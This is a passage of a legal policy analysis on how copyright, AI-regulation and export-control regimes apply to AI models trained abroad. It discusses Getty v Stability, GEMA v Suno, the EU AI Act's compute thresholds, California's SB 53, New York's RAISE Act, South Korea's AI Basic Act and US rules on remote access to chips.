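Getty won a narrow victory on trade marks because some generated images carried its watermarks. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the victory applied only to early versions of the model. The location of training did not prevent this claim, because a trade mark claim concerns the marked images, not how the developer built the model.

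### The appeal

In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argued that the term does not require an actual copy, and the judge said the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing in the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

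Getty has a reasonable argument from the text. The statute defines an infringing copy by how it was made, so the ordinary meaning of "copy" may matter less than it seems. But if an unlicensed copy at any stage of production were enough, a student's essay would be an infringing copy if the student had copied a source without a licence while writing it. The Court of Appeal could limit the definition to articles that depend closely on the copied works, but it would need a basis for that limit in the statute.

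Even if Getty won completely, a company could easily avoid this claim by answering British users from foreign servers, because it would not be importing the weights. The claim would therefore mainly affect developers who publish their weights for download.

### A German court applies American law

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers, has won two cases against AI companies in the Munich Regional Court. Stokholm's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that in the first case, the court found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used song lyrics by nine German authors. OpenAI is appealing. The second case, *GEMA v. Suno*, was decided on 31 July 2026 and was partly about training abroad.

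Suno is an American company whose model generates music. It accepted that it had taken six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", from YouTube for its training data. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists the four infringements that the court found. Two different laws applied to them:

| What Suno did | Where | Law applied |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the songs to train its models | United States | American |
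| Stored the songs in the models | Servers in Germany | German |
| Offered the model to the public | Germany | German |
| Gave users recognisable versions of the songs | Germany | German |

Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that when a defendant is based outside Germany, German courts usually deal only with what it did in Germany. To hear a claim about copying in the United States, the Munich court relied on a special statute that lets collecting societies bring all their claims against the same infringer in one court. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that publishers and record labels cannot use this route themselves.

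After accepting the claim, the Munich court applied American copyright law to the training in the United States. Suno relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The court distinguished two American decisions from 2025 on fair use in AI training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the copyright owners in those cases had not shown that the models' outputs closely reproduced their works or that the models had harmed their market. Suno's model produced music very similar to the originals in response to simple prompts, and the court thought the service competed with them.

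The Munich court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training "within the territory of the United States of America". The penalty for each breach is 250,000 euros, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The judgment is not final, and Suno may appeal.

The court held Suno liable for training because it found that the training broke American law. It applied German law to the storage and the service, which were in Germany. Bristows calls this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability, but that description is too broad for the training itself.

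This limits how much the decision discourages relocation. *Muscles from Munich*, written before the judgment, predicted that American law would govern the American training even if the court accepted jurisdiction, because the EU's Rome II regulation applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. If Suno had trained its model in a country that permits such copying, the Munich court would have had to apply that country's law, and GEMA's training claim would have failed. A developer can therefore still benefit from moving training to a country with more permissive law, but gains little from moving it to one with similar law.

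Courts elsewhere have also had to separate who may hear a case from whose law applies. In November 2025, the Ontario Superior Court agreed to hear Canadian news publishers' claims against OpenAI, over the company's objection that the case belonged elsewhere. The jurisdiction ruling did not settle whether Canadian copyright law covers training abroad. In 2024, in *ANI v. OpenAI*, a case brought by an Indian news agency, the Delhi High Court listed as a question whether it has jurisdiction given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States.

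### A copy inside the model

GEMA's claim about storage did not depend on where Suno had trained the model. The court found that versions of the model on German servers had memorised the songs, because short, open-ended prompts could reconstruct large parts of them. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold a picture or a recording. If the weights contain a song, putting them on a server in Germany makes a copy there, and German law applies to that copy.

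The Freelance describes the Munich ruling as a direct contradiction of *Getty*. The courts did reason about models differently, but they also had different evidence. The Munich court had outputs that closely matched six famous songs. Getty had dropped its claim about outputs, so the English judge did not consider it, and she found no stored photographs in the model. Both courts could agree that a model infringes when it contains a protected work, but disagree about how to tell whether it does.

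Suno might avoid the storage claim by moving its models to servers outside Germany. The claim about outputs would be harder to avoid because German users would still receive them. The court held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs because the model and its training data had determined their content.

The table shows what a copyright owner in country A of the running example could expect under each approach, leaving aside GEMA's special access to the courts.

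| What happens | If A follows *Getty* | If A follows *Suno* |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and its contractors copy the work for training in B and C | No infringement of A's copyright | No infringement of A's copyright, though the training may break the law of B or C |
| The finished weights stay on servers in B | No import into A | No stored copy in A |
| The developer moves the weights to a server in A | Infringement only if the weights contain the work | Infringement if the weights contain the work |
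| Users in A receive recognisable versions of the work | Undecided, because Getty withdrew this claim | Probably infringement by the developer |

The developer can avoid the claim over stored copies by keeping the weights abroad. To avoid the claim over outputs, it must either stop the model from reproducing the work, as Stability tried to do by blocking prompts, or stop serving users in A. None of these steps requires retraining the model without the work. A copyright owner whose work influenced the model but never appears in its outputs may have no claim in A.

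### Looking up an article is a separate act from training on it

A chatbot can also use a work it was never trained on. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches the web when a user asks a question, fetches relevant pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. This lets the model answer questions about recent news. *Like Company v. Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice, concerns both training and retrieval.

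Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and of reproducing the articles in Gemini's answers. It relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the "online use" of their publications. A Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, heard this one on 10 March 2026, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*.

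According to IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, asked Google at the hearing where the training had taken place. If Rome II required courts to apply the law of that country, EU copyright law might not cover training outside the EU.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), gives two reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an online use of a press publication. In the opinion, Szpunar still discussed training outside the EU, but he treated it as hypothetical and warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional.

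He took a firmer position on retrieval. He considered it an online use of the articles and thought the EU could regulate it without breaching the principle of territoriality. He advised that retrieval can infringe the publishers' right in some circumstances. The Court does not have to follow his advice and has yet to rule.

Retrieval, like inference in the patent cases, is easier to tie to a country than training is, because a chatbot fetches a Hungarian article to answer a user, who is often in Hungary. But a ruling that follows Szpunar would help copyright owners only against systems that retrieve their work. It would not entitle publishers to payment for training abroad.

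### The EU's demand for a copyright policy

The EU's AI Act addresses training abroad by regulating the resulting model. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must provide for identifying and respecting reservations of rights, using state-of-the-art technology.

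These reservations come from an earlier EU directive. It allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of data, unless the owner has reserved that right. A news site can therefore opt out through a notice that software can read. A developer training in the EU has to respect the notice, but one training elsewhere might have no such duty under local law.

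Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is meant to remove that difference. It states that a provider placing a model on the EU market should meet the copyright obligation wherever the copying for training took place. The stated purpose is to stop providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards abroad.

Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, identifies a tension between copyright law, which applies the law of the place where training happens, and the AI Act, which covers any model made available to users in the EU and also tries to reach training outside it. Critics can fairly say that the Act exports EU copyright law. Suppose country B lets developers train on any published article, and a Hungarian publisher has opted out of training. A developer that trains a model in B and sells it in the EU has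 to leave out that publisher's articles or obtain a licence, although B's legislature chose to require neither.

Defenders can reply that the duty is a condition of selling a model in the EU, like a country's requirement that timber importers show that the trees were felled legally. The EU does not forbid anyone to copy articles in B, and a developer that dislikes the condition can sell its model elsewhere.

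This is a good answer to the claim that the EU lacks authority, since a state may normally decide what companies sell on its territory. It is less convincing about the practical effect. A timber company can send its certified wood to Europe and the rest elsewhere, but a developer cannot easily remove the Hungarian articles from a finished model, and would have to repeat much of the training to make a separate one for the EU. Many would train one model to the EU's standard and sell it everywhere, so EU opt-outs would also shape the model that B's own citizens use.

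A separate difficulty is that Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which ordinarily does not apply to copying in B. A provider that trains in B could therefore argue that it complies because it breaks no EU rule. Recital 106 points to the opposite answer. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty that the article does not contain. The EU's best reply is that Article 53(1)(c) expressly mentions opt-outs, and that this would achieve little if a provider could avoid them by renting chips outside the EU. A clearer article would have required providers to respect these opt-outs when training any model they offer in the EU, wherever they train it.

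The duty also differs from copyright in who can enforce it and what a breach means. If a developer ignores a publisher's opt-out abroad, the developer's poor policy does not by itself give the publisher a copyright claim in the EU. Conversely, a good policy is no defence to a copyright claim, and the Munich court rejected the idea of such a defence in *Suno*. Bristows explains that the court treated the AI Act as making copyright easier to enforce, not as replacing it.

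### Britain's rejected amendment

Britain considered a stronger rule in 2025. The House of Lords amended a data bill to require operators of AI models and web crawlers with links to the UK to comply with UK copyright law wherever the training took place. Baroness Kidron, an independent member and film director, proposed the amendment. The government opposed it, and the House of Commons removed it.

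The amendment would have avoided both of Getty's difficulties, because it required only a link with the UK, such as a significant number of users, and not training or a download there. It was also more direct than the EU's rule, because it required operators to comply with copyright law, not just to have a policy for doing so. That would have strengthened the objection about exporting domestic law. An operator with users in several countries could have faced several copyright laws for one training run, with some allowing what others forbid.

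As eventually passed, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI. In that report, published in March 2026, the government no longer favoured its plan to let developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. Dropping the plan preserves owners' rights over training in Britain, but those rights are of little use against a developer that trains abroad and keeps its weights there.

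## AI laws that apply to whoever serves the domestic market

The EU requires a copyright policy for models sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained them. The EU's other rules on advanced models work in much the same way, and California, New York and South Korea have since passed laws with a similar reach. A developer that rents chips abroad is still subject to these laws, but can sometimes avoid them by keeping its model off the market.

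### The EU: selling a model, or using its output

Two provisions in Article 2 of the EU AI Act matter for computation abroad. Point (a) covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Point (c) covers foreign providers and deployers of an AI system if people use its output in the EU.

Point (c) reaches further, but it applies only to systems, meaning finished applications, not to the models inside them. If a recruitment firm in country B uses an AI tool there to rank applicants for a job in Hungary, the Act covers the tool because its output is used in Hungary. That alone imposes no duty on the company that trained the underlying model. The duties that depend on training compute apply only through point (a).

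Point (a) does not require the weights to enter the EU. The European Commission (2025) counts a model as placed on the market once the provider offers it there through a programming interface, a cloud service or a chatbot on a website. The Commission would therefore reject a developer's argument that it sells only answers and keeps the model to itself. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, however.

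The provider need not have run the computation either. A company that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name is the provider. If country A in the running example is in the EU, the developer there is the provider, even though it had all the training done in B and C.

If the developer were based outside the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative there before launching the model. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the regulator's requests. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

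Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

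The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left points (a) and (c) and the duties on models unchanged. It mainly affected AI systems, postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment to December 2027 and those on AI in regulated products to August 2028. The recruitment firm in B therefore has little to do under the Act for now, while a company that sells a large model in the EU already has a full set of duties.

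### A notice that can fall due before training starts

Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider that claims its model is an exception must supply the evidence. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider arrived at it.

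The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation before pretraining begins, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the example, the pretraining in B uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP over about 94 days. A developer renting 25,000 chips for three months would know roughly how much computation they will do, so it could make this estimate in advance. If it settled its plans a month ahead, the notice would be due before the chips in B started work. If the two weeks ran instead from when the pretraining passed 10^25 FLOP, on the fourteenth day, the notice would be due around day 28.

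The threshold may change, since the European Commission describes it as "currently under review". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the pretrained model in the example would fall below it. The finished model, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would still be above it if both stages count.

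### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. Most of its duties fall on large developers, whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

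A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Any frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it makes the model available to others. It must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

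None of these duties depends on where the model is trained, and the definition of a frontier developer does not require an office, a data centre or a customer in California. In effect, the law applies to a developer because it trains very large models. But California's courts have their own presumption against extraterritoriality, and SB 53 has no clause on its territorial reach, so a developer with no business in California could argue that the law does not apply to it.

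That argument is weaker against New York's RAISE Act, because the Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Any one of the three is enough, so a developer that trained its model entirely in B and C would still be covered if it offered the model to New Yorkers.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version defined large developers by their spending on training compute and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and brought most of the Act into line with SB 53, including its $500 million revenue test. The Act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

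In the running example, the developer would be a frontier developer under SB 53 from the start of training if it planned both stages by then and the law counts them together. If it had planned only pretraining, it would not become one until it decided to add enough reinforcement learning to pass 10^26 operations. Whether it is a large frontier developer depends on its revenue, which the example does not specify.

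### South Korea's clause on acts abroad

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea (Article 4). If country A were South Korea, the Act would clearly cover the developer's service.

The clause could also cover training. Article 32 requires operators of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The Act itself sets no deadline for submitting the results and leaves the details to the minister. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic agent if its revenue or number of Korean users is large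 enough.

One drawback of a test based on effects, which Lord Justice Aldous saw in *Menashe*, the British casino case, is that almost anything can have an effect. A model sold only in Japan might affect the Korean market by helping Japanese firms undercut Korean ones. The legislature probably did not mean to regulate that model, but Article 4 does not specify how direct or large an effect must be.

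The table sets out the four laws as they would apply if country A were each place in turn.

| Law | Connecting factor | Compute threshold | Main report and when it is due | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on models | Placing the model on the EU market | 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Covered |
| California, SB 53 | Being a frontier developer, with no stated link to California | 10^26 | Public report by the time of launch; incident reports within 15 days | Covered, if the two stages count together |
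| New York, RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating the model at least partly in New York | 10^26 | Similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Covered from January 2027, on the same condition and if its revenue is high enough |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Effect on the Korean market or users | 10^26, with further conditions | Results of risk management, with no deadline in the Act | Covered, on the same condition and if the system meets the decree's other tests |

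None of the four lets the developer off because the chips were in B and C.

### The American federal duty that lapsed

Before any of these laws applied, the United States had a federal reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies developing models using more than 10^26 operations of training compute to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls this the first living example of a compute threshold.

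The order also required reports on large computing clusters, including their location. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the threshold as a single data centre with very fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. In the running example, the clusters in B and C each have 25,000 H100 chips and a peak capacity of about 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second, a quarter of the threshold. Neither cluster would have been large enough to report, although the two training stages together exceed the order's threshold for models.

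In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to implement the order by requiring quarterly reports from "covered U.S. persons". The term included American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. An American developer would therefore have had to file reports even if it trained in B, but a foreign contractor working entirely in C would not. The department never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

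Congress has not enacted a replacement. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news site Transformer, describes bills pending in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A rule on release could cover a model trained abroad once the developer offered it in the United States. Evaluators inside a company could probably follow its work overseas only if the statute expressly gave them that power.

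### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose the developer in the example finishes its model but does not sell it, and its engineers use it to write software and design the next model.

Whether EU law applies depends on where and how the engineers use the model. A recital of the EU AI Act exempts a model that its provider uses only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model with systemic risk does not qualify for this exemption.

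But a developer that cannot use the exemption has not necessarily placed its model on the market. The Commission's statement concerns a provider that builds its model into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes the provider's own use of it within the EU. If the engineers work in the EU, the developer has probably put its system into service this way, and the duties on models would apply. If they work in B, point (a) of Article 2 probably does not apply. People in the EU might still use the output, such as the finished software, but under point (c) that would trigger only the rules on systems.

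SB 53 covers unreleased models better than the other three laws. A large developer has to assess the risks of internal use as part of its framework and send California regular summaries of those assessments, whether or not it sells the model. South Korea would have to show that an unreleased model affected its market or users, which would be difficult before something went wrong.

### Models withheld from one market

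A developer can also sell its model everywhere except in the country whose rules it dislikes. Kumar and Manning warn that their forecasts may overstate the number of regulated models for this reason, because neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to models trained and offered only elsewhere. This limit of market-based rules matters little if the EU's concern is what a model does to its users, since the model isn't offered there. But if the concern is a cyberattack or an engineered disease, the harm could reach the EU from a country where the model is on sale.

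A developer may even be able to sell most of a model's abilities in a market where it doesn't offer the model itself. Harned describes a company that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a large "teacher" model, then uses the teacher to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but stays below that threshold. The company offers only the student in the EU.

The manoeuvre can fail because, as Harned notes, compute is not the only test for high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 also refers to technical tools and benchmarks. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. But the regulator would then have to find the student model and demonstrate its abilities, whereas the compute threshold puts the burden on the provider. The outcome also depends on whether the teacher model's computation counts towards the student's total.

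### Weights published abroad and run at home

If a developer in B posts its model's weights on a website where people in the EU can download them, the European Commission would normally treat the upload as placing the model on the EU market. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must also cover other companies' products that contain the model. If another company ignores the exclusion and sells such a product in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

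Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, shows how hard that condition is to satisfy. The licence withheld rights to the image-processing versions from individuals and companies based in the EU, but not from end users of products containing those versions. An American firm could therefore build one of them into an app and offer the app in France. A licence that allows this probably doesn't exclude the EU clearly enough for the Commission.

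Making the downstream company responsible ensures that someone in the EU is answerable, but that company may know little about the model. Suppose a German bank downloads weights that the developer has barred from the EU and uses them to build its own assistant. Under the Commission's approach, the bank would be the provider because it put the system into service in the EU. It would have to document training that it did not carry out and perhaps cannot reconstruct. A large bank can decide not to take on that duty. A student who runs the same weights on a rented server for private purposes is hardly a provider, and Article 2 exempts purely personal use from deployers' duties, so there may be nobody in the EU who is answerable for the model.

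### A duty that begins before there is a sale

Article 52 of the EU AI Act can require notice while a model is still being trained, or earlier, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) also notes. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a provider refers to someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A developer halfway through a training run in B could argue that it is not yet a provider.

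The Commission has a good answer when the developer intends to sell in the EU. Article 52 refers to the moment when "it becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold, wording that would have little effect if the duty could begin only at launch. Giving notice is also a light burden, since the developer can continue training. The two provisions are consistent if Article 2(8) protects the development work and Article 52 requires a future seller to announce it.

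That reading does not help if the developer has not decided where to sell. It could train the model in B, see how well it performs, and only then choose whether to enter the EU. If it stays out, there is no sale for the duty to attach to. If it enters, it notifies late, but the Commission would have to prove what the developer intended months earlier. Training can be finished by then, so the EU would have lost the early warning the notice was meant to provide.

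SB 53 avoids the difficulty by covering anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model that will be large enough. A legislature that wants notice of every large run its own companies control could go further and apply the duty to whoever orders the computation, like the hypothetical rule on domestic acts in the opening table. Neither approach would cover a foreign developer with no connection to the country until it tried to sell something there.

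### How far an American state may reach

A US state faces a constitutional limit that the EU and South Korea do not. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and courts infer that states may not obstruct that commerce too much. The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California law against selling pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost of complying.

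No Supreme Court justice accepted the pork producers' argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the court that companies selling in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States". The court also voted five to four to reject the producers' claim that the law's burden on commerce outweighed its benefits.

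On a broad reading, *Ross* settles the matter for AI. If California can set conditions on pork based on how a farmer in Iowa keeps pigs, it can require a safety report on a model based on how a developer trained it in Texas. The report is also a lighter burden than rebuilding a barn, which the farmer may have to do, because the developer only has to publish documents and can train the model as it likes.

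*Ross* can be read more narrowly because the pork law applied only to sales in California. The court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) as a case about a law that directly regulated transactions in other states between people with no connection to the regulating state. SB 53 looks more like the law in *Edgar* if it applies to a company that trains a model in Texas and does not offer it to anyone in California. Most of the justices in *Ross* also accepted that a court may strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Developers could argue that fifty different reporting regimes for one model would be such a burden.

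The narrow reading is more faithful to what the court decided, but it threatens these laws only where they reach developers that do not serve the state's residents. A developer that serves Californians is in much the same position as a farmer who sells them pork. If a developer does not serve Californians, a Californian court could avoid the constitutional question by applying the state's own presumption against extraterritorial application and holding that SB 53 does not cover the company. New York's Act is safer because it requires the model to have some link with the state, though the words "in part" leave it open to dispute how small that link can be.

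Neither reading fully covers training in another country, because *Ross* was about trade between American states. In *Japan Line, Ltd. v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court applied a stricter test to a state tax on foreign shipping containers, asking among other things whether the tax prevented the federal government from speaking "with one voice" in foreign trade. A developer with data centres in B and C might invoke that case against a state law on training. The state could reply that it is regulating a service sold to its own residents, and that Congress can override the law at any time.

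### Whether developers stay or withhold their models

All these laws rely on developers wanting access to the market more than they dislike the rules. Bradford (2020), in *The Brussels Effect*, explains why they often do. When a large market sets strict rules and a company cannot cheaply make separate versions of its product, the company tends to follow those rules everywhere. AI models fit this description fairly well. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. Preparing a notice and a set of documents costs far less, so few developers would train a second model for Europe.

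The opposing view is that a developer can leave Europe out instead of building a second model. Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Apple launched its AI features there several months after their American release. Kumar and Manning also expect that compute thresholds may make a market less attractive for releasing covered models.

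These cases are weaker evidence against the AI Act than they seem. Meta's complaint was largely about data protection and Apple's was about competition law, both of which can affect how a product works. Apple eventually released its features. When the EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but kept offering its AI assistant to Europeans.

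How much a developer loses by withholding a model from a country also depends on the type of model. A company that sells subscriptions loses customers to rivals every month it stays out. One that publishes its weights for free loses much less, and one that built a model for its own research loses nothing. Smaller countries have less to offer developers. If New Zealand, with about five million people, copied the EU's rules and added a requirement of its own, a developer might reasonably decide that the sales did not justify the work. New Zealand would do better to accept the notice and documents that the developer had already prepared for the EU.

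## Export controls that follow the chips and the customer

A developer that never sells its model in a country can ignore that country's market rules, but it still needs chips to train and run the model. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, and the United States controls them even after they leave the country. For years it restricted who could obtain the chips abroad but not who could rent time on them, so Chinese companies that could not buy the chips used them in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere. The US government tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

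### How American law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's export controls on sensitive commercial technology. Its regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one foreign country. A Singaporean company that buys an American server may therefore need US permission to send it on to China or to sell it to another company in Singapore.

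Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and many go to foreign customers without ever entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings these chips under American law too. It covers certain items made abroad with American technology or software, or in factories that depend on American equipment. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule's version for advanced chips still applies worldwide. Export law continues to apply to goods after they leave the country, unlike the patent law in *Deepsouth*, which no longer covered the shrimp machine once its boxes had been shipped abroad.

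Licence requirements also depend on who the customer is. Even before November 2026, a supplier needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. Group D:5 consists of the countries under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 of them, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

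It was once unclear whether this test applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the test applies wherever the subsidiary is located. Officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rules, but according to the outlet, Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months.

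### Why renting was not exporting

Export law applies to items, meaning goods, software and technology, and renting out computing power moves none of them. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also took the view that a company did not export a program by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they could not download it. The Federal Circuit similarly limited import law to material things in *ClearCorrect*, the case about digital models of teeth.

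Whether a company owns or rents its chips makes little practical difference for AI. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 chips in Malaysia can train the same model as one that owns 2,000 chips in Shanghai, and it can bring the weights home as a file.

The Wall Street Journal described two such arrangements in 2025. That March, four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives that held training data for a model. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. In the other case, an Indonesian telecoms company bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, where INF Tech, an AI company from Shanghai, was to use them.

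Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, is a larger supplier. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as providing computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China itself. Such diversion would be smuggling, which was already illegal, whereas renting out chips in Malaysia could be lawful.

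Smuggling may be the larger problem. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which exceeds the capacity of the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping there. Some of that gap is expected, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The figures also include servers without AI chips. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers. The trade data are good evidence that AI chips reach China through third countries, but weaker evidence for any particular total.

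### Three earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Whether a provider was covered depended mainly on its nationality. The proposal extended to foreign companies that resold an American provider's service, but it would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on training.

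The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was much broader. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains that each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export rules. That was roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a country could double its quota through an agreement with the United States. The quota would have limited how many chips a country could rent out to Chinese companies.

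The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. It was the only one of these measures to regulate the result of training as well as the means. But industry and allied governments protested, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the control on weights.

A third measure, in January 2026, concerned sales to China itself. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) allowed a supplier to apply for a licence to sell certain chips there if it met several requirements:

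- Its shipments of the product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.
- The buyer had to check its own customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The last condition made a chip's owner responsible for who used it over a network. But it applied only to chips sold under these licences, so it had no effect on a data centre in Malaysia.

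### What the November 2026 rule requires

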